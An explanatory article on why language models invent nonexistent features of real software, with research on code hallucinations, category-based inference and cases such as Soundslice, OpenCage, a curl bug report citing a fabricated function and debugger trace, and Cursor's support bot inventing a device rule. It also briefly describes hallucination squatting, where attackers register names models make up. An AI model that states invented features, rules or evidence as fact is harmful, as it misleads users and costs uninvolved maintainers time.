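# Why language models invent plausible but nonexistent features of real software products

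## What does it mean for a model to invent a software feature?

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes tell people that a program has a feature it has never had. For example, a user of a little-known video editor might ask how to steady shaky footage, and the assistant might answer that the Effects menu has a "Stabilize" command with a slider for strength. Most video editors have such a command, but this one does not, and the user searches the menus for ten minutes before giving up. It would have been better for the assistant to say that it did not know whether this editor can stabilize footage. Researchers call such a reply, or a refusal to answer, abstention.

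Someone who knew video editors in general but had never opened the one in this example might well have guessed the same false answer. They would be relying on what we can call a category prior, an expectation about what a given kind of product usually has, based on many similar products.

### How a model produces an answer about a product

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The model learns to do this in pre-training, by predicting each token in massive amounts of text from the tokens before it (*Large Language Models Hallucination*, 2025). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls the result a base model, which approximates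 the distribution of its training text. A base model continues documents well but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further, first on instructions paired with good responses and then on human judgements of which answers people prefer (Gao, Fan and colleagues, *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, 2025).

All this training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. A model's parametric knowledge is the information it can produce from those weights alone, without looking anything up. That knowledge may rest on thousands of tutorials and forum threads for a famous program, but on only a few pages or none for an obscure one. Many assistants can also search the web or use documentation retrieval, which supplies relevant pages of a product's documentation before they answer. The assistant in the video example did neither.

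Much of the research concerns programming and uses its vocabulary. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions and parameters through which one program uses another. A package, or library, is a published bundle of reusable code that programmers install by name from a registry such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript). Each function, class or constant inside a library is a library member, and a parameter is an input that a function accepts. Gao and colleagues give the example `np.linear_regression(X, y)`, where `X` and `y` stand for the user's data. NumPy (`np` for short) is a real Python package for numerical work, but it has no such function. It can fit a straight line to data by other means, so the model invented the library member but not the underlying ability.

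### What counts as an invented feature

An invented feature is a capability, menu item, setting, function or parameter that a model attributes to a real product but that the product has never had. It is one kind of hallucination (also called confabulation), which is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no basis. Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, a special case of model errors, and note that they have little in common with human perceptual hallucinations.

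The words "has never had" exclude features that a vendor removed and features that arrived in a later version. Gao and colleagues list the example of code that calls `torch.compile()` in a version before 2.0 of PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. The code fails, which looks much like an invention to the person running it, but the function exists in later versions. A company may also add a feature after a model has wrongly attributed it to the product, but the model's answer was still an invention when it was given. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) calls such falsehoods relative because they are false now but could become true, unlike a claim that contradicts a theorem, which no software update can make true.

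A model can also name a real feature but describe it wrongly, for example by placing it in the wrong menu or giving the wrong default value. *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (2025) separates "intent misuse", where the model picks a real method that does not suit the purpose, from "hallucination misuse", where the method or parameter does not exist or the task does not call for it. The second category is wider than invention because it includes methods and parameters that exist but are not needed. Misdescription is harder to separate from invention when the feature is real but the claimed behaviour is not. If a model says that a program's export command can write a file format that the program cannot produce, the command exists but the model has invented a capability. Dasu and colleagues make roughly the same distinction. They treat an unsuitable API as an error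 if it could meet the requirement under some reading, and as a hallucination if the model claims behaviour that the API lacks.

If the program itself does not exist, the model has invented a product rather than a feature. That case does not raise, in the same form, the question of how knowledge of similar products influences a claim about an existing one.

False claims that a model copied from a person are the hardest to separate from its own inventions. If a forum post wrongly says that the little-known editor has a stabilizer, and a model repeats it, the poster invented the feature. Kalai and colleagues describe such cases as "garbage in, garbage out" because large training collections contain many factual errors, which base models may replicate. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites TruthfulQA, a well-known test set, to illustrate how models reproduce familiar human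 misconceptions. A copied claim is a hallucination if the word means a plausible falsehood, but not if it means text without grounding in the training data or the prompt, an alternative definition that Kalai and colleagues also mention. Users cannot tell from the answer whether the model copied or invented a claim. Error messages and lists of a product's real settings don't show where a false name came from either, so counts based on them may include some claims that originated with people.

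### Bugs, hallucinations and the perfect debugger

A program with an ordinary bug and a program that calls a nonexistent function can fail the same test, so researchers who study code need a rule for telling them apart. Dasu and colleagues propose asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what it refers to. For example, if code for quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list, splits the list at the wrong boundary, the mistake is an error, because the method is real and the debugger can correct the boundary. Code that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` contains a hallucination, because no such module exists and the programmer has to replace it with something else.

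The debugger rule is easier to apply than Gao and colleagues' definition. Their definition also requires that the output rely on fabricated, nonexistent or unsupported elements, but it distinguishes hallucination from generation error by its cause, which is overgeneralization and overconfident inference under uncertainty. A reader can't determine that cause from a line of code, but can apply the debugger rule with only the code and a reliable account of what exists.

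The rule also applies to instructions for people, although it was written for code. If an assistant sends the user to the Edit menu for a command that is in the File menu, a knowledgeable colleague can point the user to the right menu. No one can correct the directions to the missing stabilizer, because the feature doesn't exist. The rule doesn't settle near-misses. When a model writes the name of a real function with one word changed, one reader will see a slip and another an invented function.

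Other researchers define hallucination more broadly. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, note that an earlier study by Tian and others counts code errors as a type of hallucination. Miranda-Pena and colleagues disagree, comparing a syntax error to a grammatical mistake, which breaks the rules of a language without saying anything false about the world. Gao and colleagues also count it as a hallucination when a model writes bubble sort after the user asked for merge sort, although both sorting methods exist. "Hallucination rates" from different studies may therefore measure quite different things.

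### From a single parameter to a whole capability

Invention can happen at several levels, and they differ a good deal in how easily anyone can catch it.

In programming, Miranda-Pena and colleagues define hallucinations as code that would work if the imagined functions or arguments existed, and they match the levels to the errors that Python raises. A nonexistent package produces a "module not found" error, an invented library member produces an attribute or import error, and an invented parameter produces a type error. The match is imperfect because a type error also appears when code passes the wrong kind of data to a real function. Miranda-Pena and colleagues count some of those cases as hallucinations, though by the definition above they are misuses of something real.

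Packages are the easiest to check because a registry is a public list of names. A made-up package is strictly an invented product, but it belongs among the levels because programmers treat packages as parts of a language's ecosystem and because much of the measurement concerns them. A matching name in the registry can still mislead. Dasu and colleagues describe a model that recommended installing `pywfm` to read files from an oscilloscope, an instrument that records electrical signals. PyPI does have a package called `pywfm`, but it is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015.

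To check whether a function or parameter exists, the checker needs to know what the right version of the right library contains. Static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it, can supply some of this knowledge. The tools that Miranda-Pena and colleagues tried caught between 14% and 85% of library hallucinations, depending on the model and the set of problems. Judging by eye is also hard. When Dasu and colleagues compared an automatic judge's labels with human ones, most disagreements concerned answers that used a real package but invented part of its API. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024) adds that a model that has made up a function call may then make up the code that handles the function's response.

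A model can invent a software feature and still write code that runs. Dasu and colleagues tested models with programming requests that cannot be satisfied, including requests for plausible but nonexistent packages, functions and similar items. In 77% of the hallucinated answers to those requests, the code would fail because it installs, imports or calls something that does not exist. In another 18%, the model wrote ordinary working code and attached the fictional name to it in a comment or an explanation, where a registry check would not find it.

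An invented setting can be easy to detect but cause no error in use. *How Good LLM-Generated Password Policies Are?* (Vaidya, Patwardhan and Kundu, 2025) tested models on turning password rules in plain English into `pwquality.conf`, a file that tells a Linux computer how long and how complex passwords must be. A program could count the invented settings by comparing every setting in the file with the list of real ones. When a file contained a made-up setting such as `check_userpass`, Linux ignored the line and enforced the rest. A real setting with an invalid value did cause an error. For example, text in place of a number for the minimum length produced an error at the next password change, after which the system fell back on its default rules. Vaidya and colleagues conclude that the invented lines make no functional difference. That is true of the file's behaviour, but an administrator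 who reads such a line may believe in a protection that the computer does not provide.

Menu items are even harder to check. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana, 2024) reports a study of 16 people who worked in PowerPoint and Excel with help from assistants built on GPT-4. The plain version, which had no access to documentation, often referred to features that did not exist. In the paper's example, a participant who wanted to animate a shape was told to open "More Motion Paths" and choose a zigzag option. The participant could not find it, and the researchers marked the answer as a hallucination. However, Indezine's *Motion Path Animations in PowerPoint 2016 for Windows* lists Zigzag in that dialog box, while Microsoft's *Animation effects available in PowerPoint for the web* lists no motion paths at all. A difference between editions may well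 explain the participant's trouble. One doubtful example does not overturn the study's wider finding, but it shows that a careful human check can go wrong when the same product name covers several programs.

Whole capabilities are probably the hardest to rule out. To show that a program cannot do something at all, a checker has to exclude every menu, plug-in and workaround, and documentation mostly describes what a product does. Claims about private software are even harder to check because outsiders have little to compare them with. Gao and colleagues expect hallucinations about private code and proprietary APIs to be more likely and harder to detect.

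Researchers have mostly studied invented features where answers are easy to check. Miranda-Pena and colleagues gave each of six models more than 2,000 programming problems and used a computer to identify which answers failed and with what error. Khurana and colleagues had to compare the assistants' advice with the correct steps by hand, for 16 people with four tasks each. The figures on invented features therefore mostly cover packages, functions and parameters, and applying them to something like a video editor's menus is an inference.

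## What happened in the documented cases?

An invented feature often wastes one person's time and leaves no record. In most documented cases, many people acted on the same false answer, and the software's makers noticed and wrote about it.

### Soundslice

Soundslice is a website where musicians listen to, edit and practise music. It has a scanner that turns photographs of sheet music into notation the site can play. Adrian Holovaty, one of the developers, reads the scanner's error logs to see which images give poor results. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (2025), Holovaty recounts that in the months before July 2025, screenshots of ChatGPT conversations uploaded by users began to appear in the logs. The screenshots contained ASCII tablature, a simple way of writing guitar music with keyboard characters, in which each line of text stands for a string and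 the numbers on it stand for frets.

Soundslice could not read this notation and had never advertised that it could, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It*. In a 404 Media interview quoted by PC Gamer, Holovaty said that around 5 to 10 such images arrived each day for a month or two. That is roughly 150 to 600 images, from an unknown number of people.

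The uploads puzzled Holovaty for weeks. Holovaty found the explanation only after trying ChatGPT, which responded with ASCII tablature and advised creating a Soundslice account and importing the tablature there to hear it. Much of this advice was sound, since Soundslice does play music back and lets users import music from elsewhere. Only the claim that it could import ASCII tablature was false, and a newcomer had no way of knowing that.

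Holovaty told 404 Media that the team had three options. They could ignore the problem and put up with users' frustration, add banners to the site warning people about ChatGPT's advice, or spend a few hours building the feature. The banners seemed out of proportion. The team built the feature, an ASCII tablature importer, although it had been near the bottom of the list of software Holovaty expected to write in 2025. They also changed the text in the scanner to tell people about the importer.

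Holovaty knew of no earlier case in which a company had built something because ChatGPT wrongly told people it existed, and he had mixed feelings about being the first. The tool would help people, but the team had not really chosen to make it, and he wondered whether developers should build features in response to misinformation at all. The programmer Simon Willison, in a post with the same title, thought the decision was practical because writing the importer was easier than persuading OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from making the claim.

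### OpenCage

OpenCage is a German company that sells a geocoding API, which converts place names into coordinates and vice versa. The company asks new users how they heard of it, and in January 2023 some began to answer "ChatGPT". The staff noticed that many of these users made a handful of requests in the free trial and then stopped, unlike other trial users. OpenCage wrote to some of them to ask why, and a few replied that it hadn't worked.

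ChatGPT recommended OpenCage for finding a mobile phone's location from its number alone, and gave users Python code to copy and paste. OpenCage had never offered such a service, had no plans to, and had no technical means of providing one. The company was soon getting support requests about it every day. It published a post about the problem, partly to have a page to send these users to. The Decoder's *Company wins customers via ChatGPT* identifies co-founder Ed Freyfogle as the post's author.

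This was the second time OpenCage had needed such a page. In April 2022, before ChatGPT's release, OpenCage (2022) had explained on the same blog that it could not locate phones, because makers of YouTube tutorials were claiming that a simple Python script could. According to the post, the script first uses a library to turn the country code at the start of the number into a country name, so that +91 becomes India. It then sends "India" to OpenCage, which correctly returns the coordinates of the middle of India, so every phone number that starts with +91 gives the same point on the map.

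That script runs, and an automated check for made-up packages, functions or parameters would find nothing wrong, because the only false part is the claim about what the coordinates mean. The approach could easily fool someone who tried it once, saw a pair of precise numbers and did not look them up.

OpenCage had no doubt that ChatGPT had picked up its claim from the tutorials. The tutorials had brought in a handful of frustrated sign-ups, but the company called the ChatGPT problem "several orders of magnitude bigger", which was an impression rather than a count. Freyfogle attributed the difference partly to how widely people use ChatGPT and partly to their having learned to be sceptical of a stranger's video but not yet of a chatbot.

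### Copied or guessed?

The two cases would have looked much the same to the users, but their causes may be quite different. Diagnosing the cause correctly matters because removing false tutorials from the training data will not stop a model from guessing.

In the OpenCage case, a plausible human source on YouTube is early enough for ChatGPT to have copied, so it may well have been imitating people. But the date shows only that copying was possible. OpenCage offers reverse geocoding, and reverse phone lookup is a familiar kind of service with a similar name. A model could perhaps have confused the two without learning the mistake from YouTube.

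Nobody has identified an earlier page that makes the claim about Soundslice. A reasonable guess is that ChatGPT generalized from similar products, because a music program that imports one kind of notation often imports several, but nobody has tested this. Someone may have made the claim years ago in a guitar forum, and outsiders cannot search ChatGPT's training data to check.

Several kinds of evidence would help to tell the two causes apart.

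| Check | Result that favours copying | Result that favours a category prior |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for the claim | A page makes the claim about this product | Pages make it only about similar products |
| Ask an older model whose training data ends before the suspected source appeared | The model does not make the claim | The model already makes the claim |
| Ask the same question about rival products | The claim appears for this product only | The claim appears for most of the rivals too |
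| Compare the details of the answer with the suspected source | The answer repeats oddities, such as looking up a country's name to find a phone | The answer describes the feature as similar products have it |
| Train a model without the suspected pages | The claim disappears | The claim remains |

Anyone with access to the models can ask about rival products or compare details. Only a model's developer, or researchers working with a model whose training data is public, can search the data and retrain the model. No single result would identify the cause, since a false tutorial and a strong learned pattern may both contribute to the same answer.

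The person running these checks also has to turn off web search, or the assistant may repeat a page it just retrieved. The wording of the question matters too, because asking how to import tablature into Soundslice already implies that the feature exists. The importer now does exist and many articles describe it, so only a model from before July 2025 would be a fair test for that question.

Finding an earlier page also does not prove that a person invented the claim. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido traced one such page to its origin in January 2026. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen searched public code for commands that install npm packages nobody had published. The name `react-codeshift` appeared in 237 repositories (shared folders of code). It looks like a blend of `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, two real tools for rewriting JavaScript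 code.

All 237 repositories traced back to one change that a single project made on 17 October 2025, which added 47 "skills", or instruction files for AI agents (models that carry out tasks by running commands). A language model had written the files, apparently without human review. Other programmers then copied the project, and one copy was translated into Japanese. `react-codeshift` is an invented product, not an invented feature of a real one, but a false claim about a real product could spread in the same way. If a later model were trained on those repositories, the name would appear in hundreds of places in its training data, and the model would be copying a name that another model had invented.

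### Functions and commands that models kept guessing

Two other cases come closer to showing that models rely on a category prior. In both, the makers of a tool watched models try to use the same features that the tool lacked.

The first case concerns Instant, a database. Its API had a function called `tx.update`, which programmers used both to add new records and to change old ones. Models kept writing `tx.create` for new records, so the makers added it. Niki, one of the makers, describes this in *Gaslight-driven development*, a title taken from a phrase that another developer coined for the Soundslice affair. As with the NumPy function for fitting a line, the software could already do the task, and the models had made up only the name. Niki's explanation is that models have seen millions of other APIs and suggest the most obvious name, which is also what most programmers would try first.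 This explanation describes a category prior and comes from someone who saw the errors at first hand, but Niki did not test it against any other.

Niki also thought the errors could show a product's makers what beginners get wrong. Programmers who guess a function's name wrongly tend to blame themselves, read the documentation and correct their code, so the makers never hear about the mistake. With a model, the makers can see a beginner's mistakes whenever they like. This doesn't help a product with an unusual design, because the models' guesses tend towards the usual one.

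Steve Yegge went much further with Beads, a tool that coding agents use to track their tasks. In the January 2026 essay *Software Survival 3.0*, Yegge describes watching what agents tried to do with Beads and then implementing it, "over and over", until nearly every guess was correct. After four months, Beads had more than 100 subcommands, many with alternative names and spellings. Yegge says the result is not meant for people. Agents tend to abandon a tool after a few errors, and Yegge wanted them to keep using this one.

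Beads was only months old, so any model's training data could not have contained much about it. The agents therefore probably did not copy most of the wrong commands from a false tutorial. They may have relied on what they had learned from other command-line programs, or they may have misread instructions in their prompts. Yegge did not publish a list of the commands they tried, so nobody can compare them with the commands of similar tools.

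### A security report about a function that did not exist

Sometimes the false claim goes to the software's developers rather than its users. In May 2025, someone using the name evilginx sent a report to the developers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and runs in billions of devices. The report, *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025), described a serious flaw in how curl handles HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that carries web pages. It contained code for a malicious server, commands for running the attack and debugger output. According to that output, curl crashed inside a function called `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`.

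The name is believable because it begins with ngtcp2, a real networking library that curl can use, and goes on to describe a task an HTTP/3 program might well perform. But curl had no such function, and the debugger session was also fake, as curl's founder Daniel Stenberg explained in a talk that Joe Brockmeier reported in *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026). Stenberg admitted he had wasted far too much time on it. The report does not name a model, and the claim that one wrote it is Stenberg's judgement. If he is right, the model invented supporting evidence as well as a function, and that evidence made the report convincing.

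A person who asks a model to find a flaw assumes that one exists. Stenberg thinks many of the people who sent such reports sincerely believed that ChatGPT had found something. Others probably wanted the money, since curl paid between $500 and $10,000 for a real flaw.

This kind of report has since become rare. According to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), about 20% of the security reports that curl received between January and early July 2025 were "AI slop", his term for worthless text from a model, and only about 5% described real vulnerabilities. Not all of the slop cited nonexistent functions. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reports that by April slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI, and that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had risen to 15 or 16%.

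In a later post, Stenberg says the made-up reports have been "practically gone" since the spring and that reporters now often include a working demonstration of the flaw. If the demonstration runs, the reported crash cannot be in a function that does not exist. Stenberg does not establish what caused the change, but the end of the payments, better models and more careful reporters could all have contributed.

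### A support bot that invented a rule

A company's assistant can be wrong about the company's own product. In April 2025, users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, found that the program kept logging them out. One of them wrote to customer support and got an email from "Sam" saying that Cursor worked with one device per subscription "as a core security feature", as eWeek reports. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, confirmed on Reddit that Sam was a chatbot and that the rule did not exist, but by then some users were threatening to cancel their subscriptions.

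Sam invented a restriction, whereas ChatGPT had promised Soundslice users something extra, but both made claims about how a real product works. Many subscription services limit the number of devices, so Sam's answer may have come from a pattern common to such services. The bot also had the logouts to explain. A deliberate limit would have accounted for what users were seeing, which made the false answer particularly hard to doubt.

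### Who bears the cost?

The person who asked the question is harmed first, by losing an hour or cancelling a subscription for no reason. After that, the harm mostly falls on people who had no part in the conversation. OpenCage answered support requests every day about a service it did not sell, and Holovaty complained that ChatGPT was making Soundslice look bad. Stenberg estimated that each report to curl occupied three or four members of a team of seven for 30 minutes to three hours each, which adds up to between one and a half and twelve hours of work. Some of those people had only about three hours a week to give to curl.

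None of these accounts mentions any harm to the company that made the model. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay when their chatbots invent answers that sound like policy. The law is beginning to assign responsibility in cases like Cursor's, where a business runs the chatbot itself, but that doesn't help a company like Soundslice, whose trouble came from someone else's chatbot.

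The cases are anecdotes and don't establish how often models invent features. Nobody knows how many people asked ChatGPT about Soundslice and got a correct answer. The sample is also skewed toward companies that had a way to notice the problem. Soundslice found it because it keeps the images its scanner fails to read, and OpenCage because it asks new users how they heard of it. A company that does neither might see only some visitors who sign up and leave. Companies that do notice are also more likely to write about it when the story is strange.

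### When the false statement comes true

Once Soundslice had its importer, ChatGPT's advice was correct. The same weights could produce the same statement in June, when it was false, and in August, when it was true. The earlier answers were still inventions, but a researcher who tested the model in August would mark its answer correct and might credit the model with knowledge it never had.

Not every maker can build the feature a model invented, as Soundslice did. OpenCage cannot find a phone's location from its number, however many people ask for it. Cursor could have limited each customer to one device but did not want to. The developers of curl had no reason to add a function just because a report described a crash in it. Building the feature works when it is possible, harmless and takes little work, as with Soundslice and Instant, but even then the maker is choosing what to work on next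 based on a model's guess. If enough makers do this, similar products will become more alike, and models' guesses about them will more often be right.

Attackers can also make a model's false statement true. Yegge got the idea of making agents' wrong guesses real from hallucination squatting, in which someone works out which web addresses models tend to make up, registers one and puts harmful files there for the next model that visits. Eriksen registered the name `react-codeshift` to keep it from attackers and published an empty package under it. The package then got a few downloads a day, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the instructions in the copied files.

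## How does knowledge of a category become a claim about one product?

The makers of Instant and Beads saw models guess names and commands that similar tools have. In such a guess, the model applies what it learned from many products to one that its training text barely covers. Psychologists have studied the same kind of inference in people since the 1970s and call it category-based induction. A person who learns that one member of a category has a property then expects other members to have it too.

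### How people extend a property to similar things

Rips, in *Inductive judgments about natural categories* (1975), asked people to suppose that one species on an island had an unknown disease and to estimate what proportion of another species had it. *Category-based Induction* (Hampton and Cannon, 2004) quotes an example in which all the rabbits have the disease and the question is about the mice. People gave higher estimates when the first species was typical of its category, meaning that it shared many properties with the other members. Rips proposed that people who know little about how common a property is assume that it follows the pattern of properties they know better.

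In *Category-based induction* (1990), Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues studied short arguments such as "Grizzly bears love onions. Therefore, all bears love onions." They chose properties that participants had no opinion about, so participants had to rely on the relation between the animals. People who hear that robins have sesamoid bones, for example, expect the same of sparrows much more than of whales. In their account, an argument is stronger when the animals are similar and when the examples cover the category well. By the same logic, a feature found in both a free phone app and a professional editing suite is more likely to appear in a third video editor than one found in two nearly identical phone apps.

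Hampton and Cannon also found that people project properties more readily onto typical members of a category. Heit's earlier review of the research (2000) had listed no finding on whether it matters which member receives the property.

People also make these inferences about products. Moreau, Markman and Lehmann (2001), in *What Is It?*, ran an experiment with 128 students when digital cameras were so new that none of the 40 students in a preliminary test had seen or used one. The students saw an advertisement that pictured a digital camera and said it worked either like a camera or like a scanner. After one advertisement, 74% of those who had read "camera" looked for the product in a shop's camera department, compared with 32% of those who had read "scanner". Students who classed it as a camera also expected sharper pictures, about 1.8 compared with 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 3. The first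 label kept much of its influence even after the students had seen the other advertisement.

A statement about a category can be true even if it doesn't hold for every member. Linguists call sentences such as "birds fly" generics, and *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tolerance of exceptions as their hallmark. "Video editors can stabilize footage" is also a generic, so it can be true even if many of them cannot.

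### Do language models do the same?

Early language models matched human judgements of typicality only weakly. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, tested models from the generation of BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019). They compared the probability the models gave to sentences such as "A robin is a bird" with people's ratings of how typical a bird the robin is. The correlations ran from 0.24 to 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The models also resembled people only modestly in a second test, which involved extending a made-up property from one member to the whole category.

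Later models did much better on a related task. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, asked four models questions of the form "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" "Daxable" is a made-up word, so the models could not have learned the answer from their training text. Only half of the 4,032 pairs consisted of a category and a real member. The models favoured the right answer for 79% to 90% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

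The probability of "yes" also rose with how similar the two things were. The correlation was between 0.59 and 0.68 for a measure of similarity built from human judgements, which puts a bee closer to birds in general than a penguin is. For a measure built from how people use words in text, the correlation was only 0.26 to 0.42, so the strength of the effect depends a good deal on how one measures similarity.

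Rodriguez and colleagues then looked inside the models for activity that seemed to carry the judgement "this is a kind of that". They copied this activity from one question into another and checked whether the answer changed as it should. At the best location, this worked for 80% to 85% of ordinary pairs, but for only 63% to 67% of pairs where category and similarity conflicted, such as bees and birds, which are similar even though a bee is not a bird. They concluded that the models' representations of category and similarity are entangled. They did not trace the answer to individual components, such as attention heads that promote typical answers. If the finding carries over to software, a model could attribute some of a video editor's features to a screen recorder that resembles a video editor but isn't one.

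### A hidden family tree

Rodriguez and colleagues stated the new property in the question, but a model often invents a software feature from its weights alone. Testing a finished model on real products would not show how this happens, because people outside the developer cannot easily tell whether the model inferred a feature or had read about it. In *Latent Taxonomies* (2026), Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing everything the models had to learn.

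Eight invented things, with names such as "bisder" and "ruper", formed a family tree with two groups of four, each split into two pairs. Their properties were also nonsense, such as "gruffles deakly". All eight things shared two properties, each group of four shared two more, and each pair shared another two. The members of a pair therefore had six properties in common, while things from different groups of four had only two. No sentence mentioned a group or a pair, so a model could discover them only from the pattern of shared properties.

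The researchers wrote these facts as ordinary sentences and mixed them into the usual training text of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. The models had between 70 million and 7 billion weights. Their developers had published copies saved at many points during pre-training, so Sobotka and colleagues could resume pre-training from those points. The invented facts made up about 2% to 4% of the tokens for 5,000 training steps.

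The test relied on extra properties that each appeared with only one thing. For example, the training text might state that bisder "chubbles bragely" but never mention that property together with ruper, its partner. The six things outside the pair each had an extra property of their own. If a model had learned the tree, it should give a higher probability to ruper having bisder's extra property than to ruper having an outsider's. Sobotka and colleagues called the difference the induction advantage:

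induction advantage = log p(partner's property | ruper) − average of log p(outsider's property | ruper)

Here p(property | ruper) is the probability that the model continues a sentence about ruper with that property. The researchers averaged the result over 12 sentence patterns, ten of which did not appear in training. The advantage is a difference of natural logarithms, so zero means that the two kinds of property are equally probable, and about 0.7 means that the partner's property is roughly twice as probable as a typical outsider's.

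The advantage appeared in both models the researchers followed most closely, Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B. Both assigned the highest probability to facts from the training text, followed by the partner's property and then the outsiders' properties. When Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the training text, the gap between partner and outsiders collapsed. The models had still seen all the names and extra properties, so mere familiarity with the words cannot explain the original gap.

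The tree also showed up in the models' internal activity. A standard clustering method, applied to the activity for each name, recovered the whole tree from OLMo 2 1B and nearly all of it from Pythia 160M. It did not recover the tree from either model before they had trained on the invented facts.

Sobotka and colleagues call the inference "correct" when it follows the tree, but no fact makes it true that ruper chubbles bragely. Suppose that ruper is a video editor without a stabilizer and that bisder, its closest rival, has one. The same shift in probability would then push the model towards the false claim that ruper has a stabilizer.

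The advantage was larger in models that had more ordinary pre-training before they were trained on the invented facts, but it shrank as model size increased with the amount of text held fixed. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that a large model can memorize each fact separately, so there is less pressure to compress the facts into categories. They found that the larger Pythia models did memorize faster. Developers usually increase the amount of training text along with model size, so these results don't imply that today's much larger models should invent fewer features.

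The models could also pick up a grouping from the prompt, and with enough examples they followed it even when it differed from the one in the training text. This suggests that a user who describes an obscure program as "basically a free version of" a famous one may be supplying the category that the model uses to fill in the program's features.

These results are shifts in probability for made-up words, so they are only indirect evidence about why an assistant tells a user to open the Effects menu. A property can become much more probable and still be unlikely to appear in what the model writes. The researchers also supplied the verb and compared only the adverbs after it, so the models never had to choose what kind of thing to say. The tree was small and perfectly regular, whereas software categories overlap and have many exceptions. Sobotka and colleagues expect a messier tree to weaken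 the effect without reversing it, but they have not tested this.

No published experiment appears to have changed a product's category and measured which features a language model then attributes to it. The digital camera study suggests a method. Researchers could invent a program and train two models on text that differs only in whether it calls the program a video editor or an audio editor. They would then ask both models what the program can do. If the first model's answer included stabilizing footage and the second's included removing background hiss, the category label would be the only plausible cause.

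Some evidence suggests why a model might know a category's general pattern without knowing a particular product's details. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models on made-up facts about individuals. The models first learned overall statistics, such as how common each answer was, then made little progress for a while before learning facts about particular individuals. Once they began to learn those facts, they also made overconfident predictions about individuals they had never seen. Similarly, a model may know which features video editors usually have but almost nothing about a particular obscure editor.

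### How much does silence tell you?

Whether it is reasonable to guess a product's features from its category depends on what the training text includes about the product and what it omits. A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much the omissions can matter.

Suppose that 85% of video editors have a stabilizer, and that the training text never mentions one for a particular editor. If the editor is obscure, the lack of any mention is quite likely even if it has a stabilizer, so assume a probability of 0.6. If it has no stabilizer, the lack of any mention is almost certain, with a probability of 0.98. The other 2% accounts for the occasional forum post complaining that the feature is missing.

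In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such editors, 850 have a stabilizer, and the training text never mentions it for 60% of them, or 510. The training text also mentions no stabilizer for 98% of the 150 editors without one, or 147. That makes 657 editors with no mention of a stabilizer, of which 510 have one. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given evidence, the lack of a mention lowers the probability that an editor has a stabilizer only from 0.85 to 0.78.

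If a famous editor with thousands of tutorials had the feature, we would strongly expect to find it mentioned somewhere. If we set the probability of finding no mention of a real feature at 0.02, then finding none makes the feature much less likely to exist.

| Case | Silent editors with the feature | Silent editors without it | Probability that a silent editor has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure editor, common feature | 510 | 147 | 0.78 |
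| Heavily documented editor, common feature | 17 | 147 | 0.10 |
| Obscure editor, feature that only 10% of editors have | 60 | 882 | 0.06 |

As the last row shows, a reasonable guesser would mostly invent ordinary features, because an unusual feature is too unlikely to begin with to be worth guessing.

People seem to reason in a similar way about gaps in memory. Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, asked 14 students to judge statements such as that a niece had once seen a robin, on a scale from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). The average rating was 1.26 when the students knew only that she had seen some other birds. It fell to −0.10 when the person in the story was a novice who could not remember the event, and to −1.46 when the person was an expert. A feature missing from a product's thorough documentation is like an event that an expert cannot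 remember. Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, used Bayesian terms to state the general rule that an absence should count for more when it was less expected.

It is far from clear that a language model can learn this much from what pages about a product leave out. Pre-training adjusts the model's weights to predict only sentences that someone wrote. Thousands of pages about a famous editor may still have an indirect effect, because they make the features they mention more probable at the expense of others, but three pages about an obscure editor can have little such effect.

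Explicit denials would help, but documentation seldom contains them, because a list of everything a product cannot do would be endless. Designers of knowledge bases, which are large databases of facts, have the same difficulty. According to *Machine Knowledge* (2020), they aim to store only facts that hold. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) explains that large knowledge bases therefore follow an "open-world assumption", under which a missing fact is unknown rather than false. Many of the negative statements they do include are useless, such as that a tree cannot walk. *Machine Knowledge* recommends recording negative facts that contradict a common belief. OpenCage did much the same when it published a page explaining that it could not locate phones.

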